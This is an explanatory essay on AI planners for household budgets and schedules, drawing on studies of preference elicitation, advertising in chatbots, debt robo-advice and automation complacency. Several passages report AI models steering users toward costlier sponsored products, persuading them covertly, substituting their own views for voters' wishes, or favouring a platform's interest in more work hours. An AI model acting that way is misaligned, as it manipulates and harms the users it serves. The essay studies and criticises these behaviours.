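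The agent that saw past choices was right 74 percent of the time, and the agent that read instructions was right 71 percent of the time. An agent that knew nothing about the participant was right 65 percent of the time, so seeing choices added nine percentage points and reading instructions added six. Just two past choices worked as well as the written instructions if they came from the harder problems. Two choices from easy problems, where nearly everyone picks the same lottery, were less useful.

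The averages combine very different results for different people. Choices worked better for 46 percent of participants, instructions worked better for 28 percent, and the two worked equally well for 27 percent. Most participants couldn't tell which of these groups they were in. When they had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, 56 percent of those who did better with one agent than the other picked the better one, which is not clearly better than chance.

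The instructions seem to have done worse because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, an agent following them was right 73 percent of the time. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as people's own. The gap between choices and instructions was widest for people whose choices broke the standard economic theory of risk, such as by paying extra for certainty in one problem but ignoring the same difference in odds in another. People can show such preferences by choosing, but describing them takes more words.

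Colleen's planning problem differs from these lotteries in ways that probably favour instructions. The participants saw every prize and its odds, chose freely, and gained nothing by putting off a decision. Colleen's past choices reflect her boss's demands and her own lapses, which she can explain in a sentence. Ellis and Huang also scored the agents by how well they matched what people chose next. By that test, the inferred weights would score perfectly if Colleen kept working six hours of overtime every week, even if she wished she didn't. Ellis and Huang note that when stated and revealed preferences diverge, for example because people give too much weight to the present, it may be unclear which are the true ones.

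When the two kinds of information conflict, an agent has to decide which to follow. In those cases, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time. Colleen could therefore give two planners the same calendar and the same request to put her course first, and get more study time from one than from the other, without either having to explain why.

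### Delegate or trustee

Political theorists have long argued about a similar choice: whether a representative should be a delegate, who votes as the constituents would, or a trustee, who votes for whatever seems best for them. The politician Edmund Burke defended the trustee in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative owed them his judgment as well as his industry. Colleen's planner would be a delegate if it followed the wishes she has expressed, and a trustee if it served her long-term interests as it estimates them, even when she has asked for something else.

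Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles by having language models vote on American policy questions on behalf of 100 invented voters. As delegates, the models predicted how each voter would vote. As trustees, they estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for the voter in the short and the long term, and voted for the option with the higher total. In one version the total was

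U = α·(short-term value) + (1 − α)·(long-term value),

where α is the weight on the short term. Suppose a planner used this rule to choose between overtime and study for one of Colleen's evenings. It scores overtime at 70 in the short term and 40 in the long term, and study at 30 and 80. Overtime then totals 40 + 30α and study 80 − 50α, so the planner picks study if α is below one half and overtime if it is above. The planner makes up all four scores, and somebody other than Colleen may have set α.

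On questions where experts disagree, such as immigration and the minimum wage, the models voted in line with their own views more often as trustees than as delegates. The researchers had first asked each model for its view without mentioning any voter. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its view 57 percent of the time as a delegate and 72 percent of the time as a trustee focused on the long term. For GPT-4o, agreement rose from 63 to 83 percent.

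This affected some voters far more than others. Across the models, votes cast on behalf of Republican voters on these disputed questions agreed with the models' views 19 percent of the time under delegates and 62 percent under trustees. For Democrats, agreement fell slightly, from 92 to 86 percent. Agreement rose from 54 to 76 percent for voters who earned less than $50,000, but only from 73 to 78 percent for those who earned more than $100,000.

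Trustees did better on questions with broad expert agreement, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food. Three of the four models moved closer to the experts when they acted as trustees. Votes for limits on carbon emissions, for example, rose from about 75 percent to nearly 100 percent. But every model's own view on these questions already matched the experts', so the experiment can't show whether the trustees reasoned their way to the expert position or just drifted toward their own views again.

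No real people took part who could say whether the trustees had served them well. The results still suggest how a trustee could go wrong with Colleen's budget. Most financial experts would agree that she should pay off an expensive credit card before saving for a car, and a trustee that insists on this would probably help her. But experts have no consensus on how much her Fridays with her brother are worth. If the planner cuts them to serve her long-term interests, it may be applying a general opinion about restaurant spending.

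The weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in the ten-hour example are reflective because Colleen chose them after thinking. If a planner guessed the same weights from what usually benefits people like her, they might be right, but she would not have endorsed them. Where she has not yet formed a preference, a planner acting as her delegate has nothing to follow, and one acting as her trustee can only guess.

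### When the provider also has an interest

So far the planner has tried to serve Colleen, even if it has misjudged what she wants. It may also serve the company that runs it. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, model an AI agent that ranks the available options by

A = Û + b,

where Û is the agent's estimate of the user's welfare and b stands for anything else it pursues, such as completed work or sales. Delegation is faithful if the agent's picture of the user is correct and b is zero.

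Suppose the hospital supplies Colleen's calendar assistant and benefits when she works overtime. The assistant has her reflective weights but adds 0.25 to the weight on overtime. The weights become 0.55, 0.4 and 0.3, which sum to 1.25, and the formula gives 4.4 hours of overtime, 3.2 of study and 2.4 with friends. This looks like a reasonable compromise between her old week and the one she wants. A planner with no outside interest would propose the same hours if it wrongly estimated her weights as 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24, so Colleen can't tell from the plan whether the assistant has estimated her weights wrongly or is favoring the hospital.

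Zhang and colleagues study this problem for a government that taxes income. The government sees what people earn, but not their productive ability or the rule an agent used to turn their preferences into working hours. They prove that two economies can have identical incomes and identical responses to a tax change, even though the change helps workers more in one than in the other. Colleen knows more about her own abilities than the government does, but she may know just as little about the planner's rule.

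The researchers also tested how five AI models respond to a conflict of interest. Each model chose weekly working hours for a hypothetical worker from 27 options between 5 and 70 hours. Every option came with a score that combined income, fatigue and unmet needs. When the prompt told the models to act as a faithful personal assistant, they picked the highest-scoring option in all 450 runs. Each model also ran 720 times with prompts that added a platform's interest in getting more work done.

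Claude still picked the best option in 711 of its 720 runs. GPT-mini chose too many hours 196 times and too few only 11 times, and its largest increases were for the workers with the lowest wages. Qwen chose too many hours 132 times and too few 92 times, so its average was only 0.15 hours too high. Checking only that average would make Qwen look nearly faithful, even though it missed the best option in almost a third of its runs.

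Real planners rarely have a ready-made score for each option. In a separate test, the models ranked the best option first in all 89 valid answers when they could see the scores, but in only 26 of 90 when they had to calculate the scores from a formula. With neither scores nor a formula, they did so in 3 of 89. The researchers had invented the scoring rule, so the models had no way to guess it, but a planner that has to guess Colleen's weights is in much the same position.

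### Advertising and paid placement

Commissions can have a much larger effect than in the working-hours test. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models the role of a travel assistant and suggested favouring airlines that paid for sponsorship. The sponsored flights cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the others $500 to $699. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83 percent of the time. In another test, GPT-5.1 interrupted purchases with sponsored alternatives in 94 percent of cases.

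Users may be able to protect themselves fairly easily. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated experiments of this kind on twelve models and found that asking for a comparison table, in about thirty tokens (roughly two dozen words), removed the preference for sponsored products in all of them. A table makes it hard to leave out a cheaper flight. This defence did not apply to sponsored products that were themselves harmful. The user also has to think of asking, which Colleen is less likely to do if her planner books things by itself.

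Most people don't seem to notice when a chatbot steers them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book to keep, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Of the readers who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent chose one, which is close to chance. A chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally raised this only to 26.8 percent. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, 61.2 percent chose a sponsored book, and fewer than a quarter of those readers reported any bias.

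Labels helped little. When the researchers warned readers in advance and marked the books "Sponsored", 55.5 percent still chose a sponsored book, a drop that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, it persuaded fewer people (40.7 percent), but only about 15 percent of readers reported any bias.

The experiment doesn't show that the readers ended up with worse books. Sponsorship was random, and readers in every group were about equally likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After learning which books were sponsored, only about 5 percent more of the persuaded readers gave theirs up. Choosing a book is also a small decision, whereas a credit card with a higher interest rate would cost Colleen money whether or not she was happy with it.

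In these experiments, the researchers told the models to promote something. By the companies' own accounts, advertising in the large assistants is more restrained. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ChatGPT shows labelled ads below its answers to some users of the Free and Go plans, but shows none on the more expensive plans. Anthropic promises to keep ads out of Claude, and the AI search engine Perplexity says that sellers can't pay to appear among its related products. The paper found no publicly documented product that auctions places inside the answer. Advertising of this kind is closer to the neutral listing in Salvi's experiment, which barely influenced readers, than to the more effective persuasion.

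Ads in ChatGPT are nevertheless moving closer to financial advice. US users on the Free and Go plans can link their bank accounts to ChatGPT, and by August 2026 OpenAI allowed some finance ads (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*). OpenAI had changed its advertising rules four times since March. Its advertising system infers what a user is looking for over several turns of conversation, then runs an auction (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*).

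OpenAI has also tested ads that open a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*). That format is closer to the persuasive chatbot in the book experiment, although users have to click on an ad to reach it. The company that owns the comparison site BestMoney already gets just over 1 percent of its finance conversions, such as completed applications, from ChatGPT's ads, according to *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner's finance conversions* (Constantin, 2026).

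PPC Land reported in *chatGPT can read your bank statements now heres what it knows* that OpenAI wants ChatGPT to recommend a credit card, show users their odds of approval and then take them to an application, with the software company Intuit handling part of the process. This could save Colleen an evening of comparing cards. But if a provider earned a fee for each approved application, it would earn more by recommending a card she is likely to get than by advising her to pay off the one she has.

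Banning ads would also have drawbacks. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI platforms, finds that advertising can pay for a useful service for people who would get none if the platform relied on subscriptions alone. A better assistant understands more precisely what the user needs, which makes ads more valuable but also means users lose more when ads distort its answers. Limiting advertising reduces both the distortion and the money available to improve the free service.

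Colleen could pay for a subscription without ads, but a company that charges her every month still earns more if she keeps needing help with her budget than if she learns to manage it herself.

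## What happens to debts, spending and schedules when people use a planner

A better plan helps only if people carry it out, so to find out whether planners work, researchers have to track what people do after they get the plan. They have done this most carefully for debt repayments, where a computer can work out the best plan exactly. The results for spending are mixed, and there is very little evidence on how planners affect people's use of time.

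### A trial of automated debt advice

In the summer of 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority, a British financial regulator, tested automated advice online with 3,423 adults who broadly resembled the UK population (Chak, Croxson and colleagues, 2022, *Robo-Advice for Borrower Repayment Decisions*). Each participant divided an imaginary sum among two, three or four loans, trying to keep the next month's interest and late fees as low as possible. They earned 10p in real money for every £8 they saved, up to a maximum bonus of £2.

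In one of the easy problems, participants had £1,000 and three loans. The best answer is to pay off the loan with the highest interest rate and put whatever is left toward the next highest.

| Loan | Best answer | Equal split | Worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,040.55 at 22.5% | £0 | £333.33 | £1,000 |
| £466.74 at 45.9% | £120.96 | £333.33 | £0 |
| £879.04 at 49.5% | £879.04 | £333.33 | £0 |
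| Next month's interest | £28.81 | £34.93 | £45.57 |

The researchers scored each answer by how much of the possible savings it lost:

(interest paid − lowest possible interest) / (highest possible interest − lowest possible interest).

Compared with the best answer, the equal split costs £6.12 more and the worst answer costs £16.76 more. The equal split therefore loses just over a third of the possible savings.

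Everyone solved nine problems in three phases. Each phase had an easy problem, a medium one that added minimum payments and late fees, and a hard one that also added distracting sales language. In the first and last phases, everyone worked alone. In the middle phase, one group still worked alone, a second could ask for free advice, and a third could ask for free advice with a short explanation of the method. The other two groups had to bid for advice, one with the explanation and one without. Nobody learned how well they had done on any problem.

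The adviser was a simple program, not a language model. It filled in the best payments on the screen, and participants could accept or change them. The researchers told participants that the suggested payments were optimal.

In the first phase, when people worked on their own, they lost 21.9 percent of the possible savings on average, and more than two-thirds of their answers were not the best possible. About one answer in five was worse than the median result of splitting the money at random. Similar mistakes would cost an average American family with $6,270 of credit card debt an estimated $222 a year.

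Free advice removed nearly all of this loss for people who took it, cutting it by 19.6 percentage points. Among everyone eligible for free advice, including those who turned it down, the loss fell by 14.6 points. The smaller figure better predicts what would happen if a bank or government offered such a tool to the public. People with little financial knowledge gained the most, mainly because they had made the largest mistakes before.

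Participants who received advice changed the recommended payments only 5.7 percent of the time. It was more common to refuse the advice altogether, which participants did on about a quarter of the problems even though it was free. They refused more often when the advice came with an explanation, perhaps because they did not want to read the explanation again. By the third problem with advice, 40 percent turned down the explained version, compared with 21 percent for the plain one.

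Of the people who refused advice, 54 percent wanted to make their own decisions, 22 percent found it too expensive, and 21 percent thought they could do better than the program. The last group was wrong, because the program gave the best possible answer. Wanting to decide for yourself isn't a mistake in the same way, since some people may accept a slightly higher interest bill to do so.

### How much people would pay for advice

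In the paid groups, participants bid the most they would pay for advice on a problem, and a computer then drew a random price. If the price was below their bid, they got the advice at that price. People do best under this rule by bidding what the advice is worth to them, because a lower bid can't reduce the price and may leave them without advice that was worth more to them than the price.

Participants bid an average of £6.61 per problem for advice that had a benefit of £5.17, according to Chak and colleagues' slides for *Improving household debt management with robo-advice* (2022). They may have underestimated their own ability or been paying to avoid the work. About 71 percent liked that the tool was quick and easy, and 30 percent liked not having to understand the problem.

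However, participants bid in game pounds, each worth only 1.25p of the bonus. Bidding £1.44 too much would cost a participant less than 2p, so the bids are weak evidence of what someone would pay each month for a real planner.

### What people learned about repaying debts

In the last phase everyone worked alone again, which showed whether they had learned anything from the advice.

| Group | Savings lost before | Savings lost after | Improvement |
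|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 21.3% | 18.7% | 2.6 points |
| Advice on offer | 21.9% | 20.8% | 1.0 points |
| Advice with explanation on offer | 22.2% | 20.2% | 2.1 points |

All three groups improved, although the plain-advice group's improvement could be due to chance. The people who had worked alone throughout improved the most. In the abstract of their 2022 working paper, *Improving Household Debt Management with Robo-Advice*, Chak and colleagues write that using advice "crowds out learning-by-doing".

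The results support this only weakly. The researchers' p-values compare each group with its own earlier results, not with the other groups. A rough calculation from those p-values puts the gap between no advice and plain advice at 1.6 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way, and the gap between no advice and explained advice at only 0.5 points. Neither gap is statistically significant by this calculation, and the researchers call the differences economically small.

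The comparison may also understate the effect of advice on learning. The groups that could get advice include people who refused it and people who bid too little to get it. These groups still solved about half of the middle problems alone, so they missed only one or two problems' worth of practice on average. People who used the program every time might have learned less, but these averages can't show whether they did.

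Even if the 1.6-point gap is real, someone would have to solve about twelve problems alone before it added up to what they gained from one recommendation. People also learned very little from practice here. After six problems without help, the first group was still losing 18.7 percent of the possible savings.

The explanation's limited effect is more surprising, because the main rule fits in a sentence. Jonathan Reuter, one of the researchers, told Boston College that people who had received advice later went back to common mistakes, such as paying the same amount toward each card. Others paid off the smallest balance first because finishing something felt good. That second mistake sometimes costs little. In the £1,000 problem, someone who clears the smallest loan and puts the rest toward the one at 49.5 percent pays only 73p more than with the best answer. The extra 73p may be worth paying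 if clearing a loan encourages them to keep repaying the others.

The trial took a single session of about 25 minutes. Real borrowers see their interest charges every month and could learn more from them, whether they follow advice or not. They also have to decide whether to trust a program when nobody has assured them that it is right. Fincap, a British website that reviews evidence on financial guidance, notes that concerns about trust were probably weaker in the game and that nobody knows how well the findings would apply in real life.

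An AI planner could apply the same rule to Colleen's cards if her banks share the interest rates with it. Chak and colleagues suggest that lenders have little reason to build such a tool, since they earn money when customers carry debt.

### Following a chatbot's advice for a lifetime

Deciding how much of a salary to save is harder than deciding which card to pay first, because the answer depends on how much a person values the present. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2025) simulated what would happen if people followed a chatbot's answer every year of their adult lives. Their July 2026 version used GPT-5.2, and they got similar results with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

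Researchers asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a chatbot and request advice on spending and investing. They then simulated people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90, with random pay changes, job losses and investment returns. Each year, the simulation takes a request written by a real person of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces its figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 answers the request, and a second model turns the answer into dollar amounts, which the simulated person follows exactly.

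In one case, a simulated 26-year-old earned $68,810 and had $24,380 saved. The request came from someone who struggled to justify spending and wanted to go out more without sacrificing their savings. GPT-5.2 suggested an emergency fund, automatic investments of 15 to 25 percent of pay, and a separate account for fun with $300 to $600 added each month. The second model turned this advice into $44,378 of spending and $17,845 of saving for the year. The saving came to 29 percent of take-home pay, which is high for someone who had asked how to enjoy life more.

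By the usual standards of financial advice, the simulated people did well. Nearly all of them had more than $10,000 by age 30, while more than a fifth of the real respondents in every age group had less than that. Nearly all the simulated people owned stocks, mostly through diversified funds, while a third of the real respondents owned none. The simulated people moved gradually out of stocks from about age 45, as economists generally recommend.

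A single year of advice would change much less. When the researchers applied one round of advice to the respondents' actual finances, the share who owned stocks rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. They stress that the simulation shows the effect of following the advice, not just receiving it.

### Where the advice departs from economic theory

The researchers also worked out what preferences a person would need to choose these plans freely. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, β, the weight a person gives to next year's well-being relative to this year's. It is usually slightly below 1, but GPT-5.2's advice implied a β of 1.034, which means well-being would count for more the later it came. Over 40 years the weight grows to 1.034⁴⁰, or about 3.8, so a pleasant evening at 65 would be worth nearly four of the same evenings at 25.

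Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 may be setting high savings targets because people tend to fall short of them. That would make sense for someone who saves half of what they intend to, but someone who followed the advice exactly would save too much.

The advice also relied on rules of thumb. Almost a third of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10 percent, and more than 98 percent of the recommended withdrawals in retirement were at or below 4 percent of savings, a popular rule among financial advisers. When returns changed the share of a person's wealth in stocks, GPT-5.2 rarely recommended restoring the earlier share.

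The advice had a more serious weakness in how it handled job losses. Simulated incomes fell by about half, and the recommended spending fell by a similar proportion, even though most people had savings. Under standard theory, people would draw on those savings and barely cut their spending. GPT-5.2 mentioned ready cash in 84 percent of its answers, mostly to recommend an emergency fund, but its advice after a job loss left much of that fund unspent.

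### Why the wording of the request matters

The requests were part of the problem. The average question about spending was 27 words long, and only about a third of people gave dollar amounts when they described their finances. Another test used a structured request that listed the person's finances, stated assumptions about taxes and returns, and asked for professional advice based on lifetime planning. With this request, β fell to 0.99, the advice used fewer round numbers, and spending dropped less after a job loss. GPT-5.2 still did not rebalance people's investments.

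The extra figures alone do not explain the improvement. When the researchers added a person's full figures to an ordinary request, the advice after a job loss hardly changed. Colleen could give ChatGPT better numbers by linking her bank accounts, but she might also have to ask a better question, such as how to keep her spending steady if she loses her job.

Small differences in the requests added up over a lifetime. Requests from people who hadn't recently used AI for financial advice led to 5.7 percent less wealth at age 60 than requests from people who had. Women's requests led to 4.1 percent less than men's, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended fewer stocks. To find out why, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to requests that did not reveal the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the gap in recommended stock funds came from differences in what men and women wrote,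 and the rest came from the added label.

Advice that leads to less wealth isn't necessarily worse. Women asked more often about safe options, and a planner that recommends fewer stocks to someone who wants safety is following her wishes. Giving different answers to the same request because of a label is harder to defend.

GPT-5.2 also recommended different budgets in response to identical requests. When the researchers sent the same request five times, the recommended spending for the year typically varied by about $3,200 (the median standard deviation).

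### Budgets in real apps

Unlike simulated people, real people often break their budgets. *Measuring Spending With Budgeting*, by the behavioural research group Common Cents Lab, reports a 13-week experiment with 9,035 users of the finance app Clarity Money. All had tapped a button that offered to help them take control of their budget. Some then saw only a summary of their weekly spending, some set one budget for the whole week, and some set both a weekly budget and budgets for categories such as groceries.

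The budgets made no detectable difference to spending. Average spending was $676 with only the summary, $681 with a single budget and $673 with category budgets. People with budgets spent 1.3 to 1.4 times what they had planned. They opened the app more often, about once every three weeks instead of every four, but 84 percent looked at their budget five times or fewer during the experiment.

Some people gave up while setting a budget, so the groups were no longer purely random. This should have made budgets look more effective, since the people who finished were probably more motivated. The comparison group also saw its weekly spending, so the experiment shows that setting a budget added nothing to a spending summary, but not whether the summary itself helped.

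A budgeting app can make people spend more. Pocheptsova Ghosh and Huang found this in three field studies and two laboratory experiments. People who tracked their budget from memory weren't sure how much they had spent, so they left a safety margin and stayed within their budgets. Those who checked an app knew exactly how much was left and spent it, especially toward the end of the budget period, and some went significantly over. If Colleen's planner shows her on the 28th that she has $80 left for restaurants, she may spend it.

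The researchers tested six ways to prevent this. Five of them reduced the late rise in spending:

- reminding people that they could carry unspent money over to the next period
- showing a range, such as €20 to €60 spent, in place of €40
- having people add a small extra amount to their regular budget
- letting them change the budget partway through
- using shorter budget periods

Dividing the budget into several smaller ones increased total spending. The researchers suspect that people excused overspending in one category by expecting to make up for it in another. An AI planner that sets a limit for every category could increase spending in the same way.

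The range worked by making people less certain, which isn't what people usually want from a planner. A range might suit someone who asked for help spending less, but it would be hard to justify hiding the exact figure from someone who needs to know whether their rent payment will clear.

### Alerts and comparisons

Alerts about unusual spending have worked better than budgets. A large Canadian bank's app alerted users when they had spent more than twice their daily average the day before. According to *Fintech Nudges and Personal Finance Management*, from NYU Stern's Fubon Center, people who got an alert spent C$8.15 less the next day than people who didn't, or 5.4 percent of average daily spending. They cut back mostly on shopping and did not spend more later to make up for it. Partners in the same household seemed to cut back almost as much.

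People often spend less after an expensive day anyway, so the result depends on how similar the two groups were. People who received an alert were also less likely to log in to the app afterwards. If Colleen starts avoiding her planner because she expects bad news, she may miss a warning that her checking account is about to run out of money.

The American app Status Money shows users the average spending of an anonymous group of people with similar age, income, location, credit score and housing. D'Acunto, Rossi and Weber (2022), in *Crowdsourcing Peer Information to Change Spending Behavior*, found that people who spent more than their group closed 37 percent of the gap within a year of joining. People who spent less than their group increased their spending, but closed only 9 percent of the gap. At those rates, someone who spends $500 a month more than the average would cut $185 a month,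 and someone who spends $500 less would add $45.

People who join such an app may already have decided to spend less, and people often spend less after an expensive month, so their spending could fall even if the app had no effect. To separate out the app's effect, the researchers used the fact that people with similar finances could land in different comparison groups. Their spending moved toward whichever average the app showed them. They also reacted more when the group resembled them more closely, so they weren't just copying any number they saw.

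D'Acunto and colleagues do not claim that people were better off for it. An average can be useful to Colleen if she doesn't know what other people pay for groceries. But if she is saving for a car, she has no reason to spend more because her peers do.

In 2014, another American app began showing most of a group of 3,138 users how much monthly income their net worth would buy for the rest of their lives. Someone with $650,000 might see $2,000 a month. Users who saw this number under the name "Financial Sustainability Index", next to a chart of their past spending, cut discretionary spending, such as restaurants, clothes and travel, by about 15 percent, or roughly $550 a month. The cut lasted for the eight months that the app showed the index, then faded over about another eight. Users who saw the index without the chart, or under the neutral name "Life Annuity Index", did not cut their spending.

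It isn't clear that these users had been spending too much. They averaged 45 years old and were mostly well off, and the index ignored everything they would earn and save before retirement. The median user spent about $9,200 a month and had an index of $1,561, which is a normal gap for someone with twenty years of work ahead. The researchers showed one group an index raised by 20 percent, and its members cut their spending just as much. They seem to have reacted to how alarming the gap looked rather than to the exact amount they could afford.

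### Does automatic scheduling improve people's weeks?

Some calendar tools set aside time for concentrated work before meetings can fill it. Microsoft's version books focus time every day for the next two weeks. According to Microsoft's *Focus plan for Viva Insights*, the tool's progress report counts the hours of focus time the user kept, meaning those they didn't delete from the calendar. If Colleen watched television during such a block on Wednesday evening, it would still count as kept.

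*Focus Time for Wellbeing and Work Engagement of Information Workers* (Saha and Iqbal, 2023) compared 15 office workers who had automatic focus time with 10 who didn't, over six weeks. In surveys, those with focus time felt more relaxed, excited and satisfied, and less stressed, tired, angry and frustrated. This is encouraging, but two or three unusual people can shift the average in groups this small. The participants also knew whether they had the tool, which could have influenced their answers.

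In *Focused Time Saves Nine*, Das Swain, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) studied the behaviour and self-reports of people using a similar tool in their ordinary jobs, starting with 27 workers. A post on Microsoft's user forum, *Research evidence of the benefits of using Focus Time in the workplace* (2023), cites this study as evidence about short-term productivity and the six-week experiment as evidence about well-being and engagement. Microsoft sells the tool, so an independent trial with more people would be more convincing.

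*Having Lunch Now* (2025) followed people for two weeks as they used PITCH, a chatbot that helps users plan their day and reflect on it. The researchers analysed how people talked to the chatbot, but not whether their days went better.

No trial found so far measures whether automatic focus time or automatic breaks improve people's weeks by their own standards, such as finishing what they most wanted to finish. Such a trial would not be hard to design. People could write down on Sunday what they wanted from the week, and a randomly chosen half could get the automatic blocks. The following Sunday, everyone would report what they had done and whether they would choose to spend the week the same way again. The trial would need many more than 25 people, because weeks differ so much, and it would have to count what the blocks displaced, since two protected hours for one person could mean a later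 meeting for a colleague.

### What separates the successes from the failures

These studies involved different people, tools and measures, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of what works. The results probably depend partly on how much the user still has to do. The debt program filled in the payments, so participants only had to leave them unchanged, whereas people who set a budget in Clarity Money had to resist every purchase for the rest of the week. Automatic retirement contributions also work without repeated effort, which may help explain the large increases in the Save More Tomorrow plan. But automation only helps people who switch it on, and hardly any of the savers in the Philippines wanted automatic transfers.

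Information can change spending without any automation, but a number alone seems to do little. The alerts arrived right after an unusual day, and the Status Money averages gave users something to compare themselves with. The lifetime income index is the best evidence that presentation matters, because users with access to much the same information reacted differently depending on its name and the chart beside it. It is also a reason for caution, because the inflated index worked just as well, which suggests that a planner can get Colleen to spend less even if its figures are wrong.

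Effects that depend on attention may also wear off. Users looked at their Clarity Money budgets less and less, and recipients of the Canadian alerts logged in less afterwards. Brookings notes that automated advisers are meant to improve people's finances over decades, while the data often cover only a few years or even months.

Researchers can also be much more confident that a tool worked when everyone agrees on what counts as better. Paying £28.81 in interest is better than paying £34.93 on the same loans. But in most of the spending studies, lower spending counts as success. If Colleen skips a Friday with her brother because of an alert, her bank will record a saving of $60, even if she would rather have gone.

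## Why people stop checking a planner that usually works

Participants in the British debt trial rarely changed the payments the program suggested, and they were right not to, because the program always gave the best answer. But an AI planner that works from bank records or a calendar will sometimes be wrong, so its user has to decide each week whether to check the plan before accepting it. After a few months of good plans, checking starts to feel like a waste of time, which it sometimes is.

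### Complacency among pilots

Much of the early research on this problem was about pilots and other people who supervise machines. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined "misuse" as relying too much on automation and "disuse" as neglecting automation that would have helped.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed in 1993 how easily steady performance leads people to rely too much on automation. Their volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and fixed faults. The volunteers had to catch any faults that the system missed. For half of them, the system caught a constant share of the faults, either 87.5 or 56 percent. For the rest, it alternated between those two rates. The system missed about the same number of faults on average in both groups, but volunteers with a constant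 system caught only about a third of them, while the others caught 82 percent. People who only had to watch the gauges did much better, even with a constant system.

The volunteers could evidently see the faults, but they had moved their attention to the work that seemed to need it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the later experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and likewise concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it.

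Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, or they do something wrong because the system recommended it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in a simulated flight task in 1999. When the automated aid failed to flag an event, people using it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for people without one. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, people followed it about 65 percent of the time, although they had learned in training that the instruments were always right. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, neither training nor instructions prevent this bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals.

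Colleen would make the first error if her planner left the car insurance out of next month's bills and she didn't notice. She would make the second if she approved a $500 transfer while looking at a balance of $430. She has more time than the people in the simulators, who had to react quickly while flying, because she can spend all Sunday evening on a budget. But she sees far fewer mistakes than they did, so she gets less practice at spotting them.

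### When is a check worth making?

Someone who misses an error isn't necessarily complacent. Checking takes time, and a person who checks everything gives back much of the time the planner saved. A simple rule is to check a plan when

p·d·L > c,

where p is the chance that the plan contains an error, d is the chance of catching the error by looking, L is the loss it would cause, and c is the cost of looking.

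Owen, a hypothetical nurse in Leeds, has a planner that schedules his bills each week. It makes a mistake in 2 percent of weeks, and each mistake costs him about £50 in charges. He would catch four out of five mistakes if he checked, but checking takes a few minutes, which he values at £1. Each check would save him an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × £50 = £0.80, which is less than the value of his time, so he is right to skip it.

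In March he moves to a job with different paydays, and the planner starts making mistakes in 10 percent of weeks. A check is now worth £4, and he should make one every week. But he can't notice that the error rate has risen, because he no longer checks. His habit of not checking hasn't changed since February, but it has become complacency because the planner now makes more mistakes.

Owen could guard against this by checking one plan in ten. While the error rate is 2 percent, this costs him only about 2p a week more than it saves. But he would be slow to notice a rise in errors. Once the error rate reaches 10 percent, each check has an 8 percent chance of finding a mistake, so he would need 12.5 checks on average to find the first one. At one check every ten weeks, that would take almost two and a half years. An overdraft charge would probably alert him long before then, but he would get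 no such warning if the planner's mistakes only gave him worse weeks than he could have had.

Owen has more reason to check after something in his life has changed. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 2.5 percent (£1 ÷ (0.8 × £50)). If he thinks there is more than about a 6 percent chance that the new job has raised the error rate from 2 to 10 percent, his expected error rate is above 2.5 percent and he should check. Eight weeks of checks would leave him £1.60 worse off if nothing had changed, and £24 better off if the error rate had risen to 10 percent.

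The rule also assumes that Owen can still prevent the loss when he finds the mistake. If the planner pays first and reports later, and he can recover only half of the money, a check is worth half as much. The more he delegates, the less he gains from each check, although an unnoticed mistake may do more damage. According to slides on a NASA training site, more automation brings larger benefits when it works and larger problems when it fails.

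### Looking at a plan and missing the flaw

Owen's 80 percent chance of catching a mistake may be optimistic. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people supervise an AI agent that writes a step-by-step plan for an everyday task and then carries it out. It divided 248 people into four groups. One group left everything to the agent, a second could edit the plan, a third could correct each action as the agent took it, and a fourth could do both. Everyone worked through the same six simulated tasks, chosen so that the agent's plan was flawed for three and good for the other three.

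The table shows how often the agent completed three of the tasks correctly, and the average for all six.

| Task | Agent's plan | No involvement | Edit the plan | Correct the actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Set alarms | Good | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book a trip to Japan | Good | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| All six tasks | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

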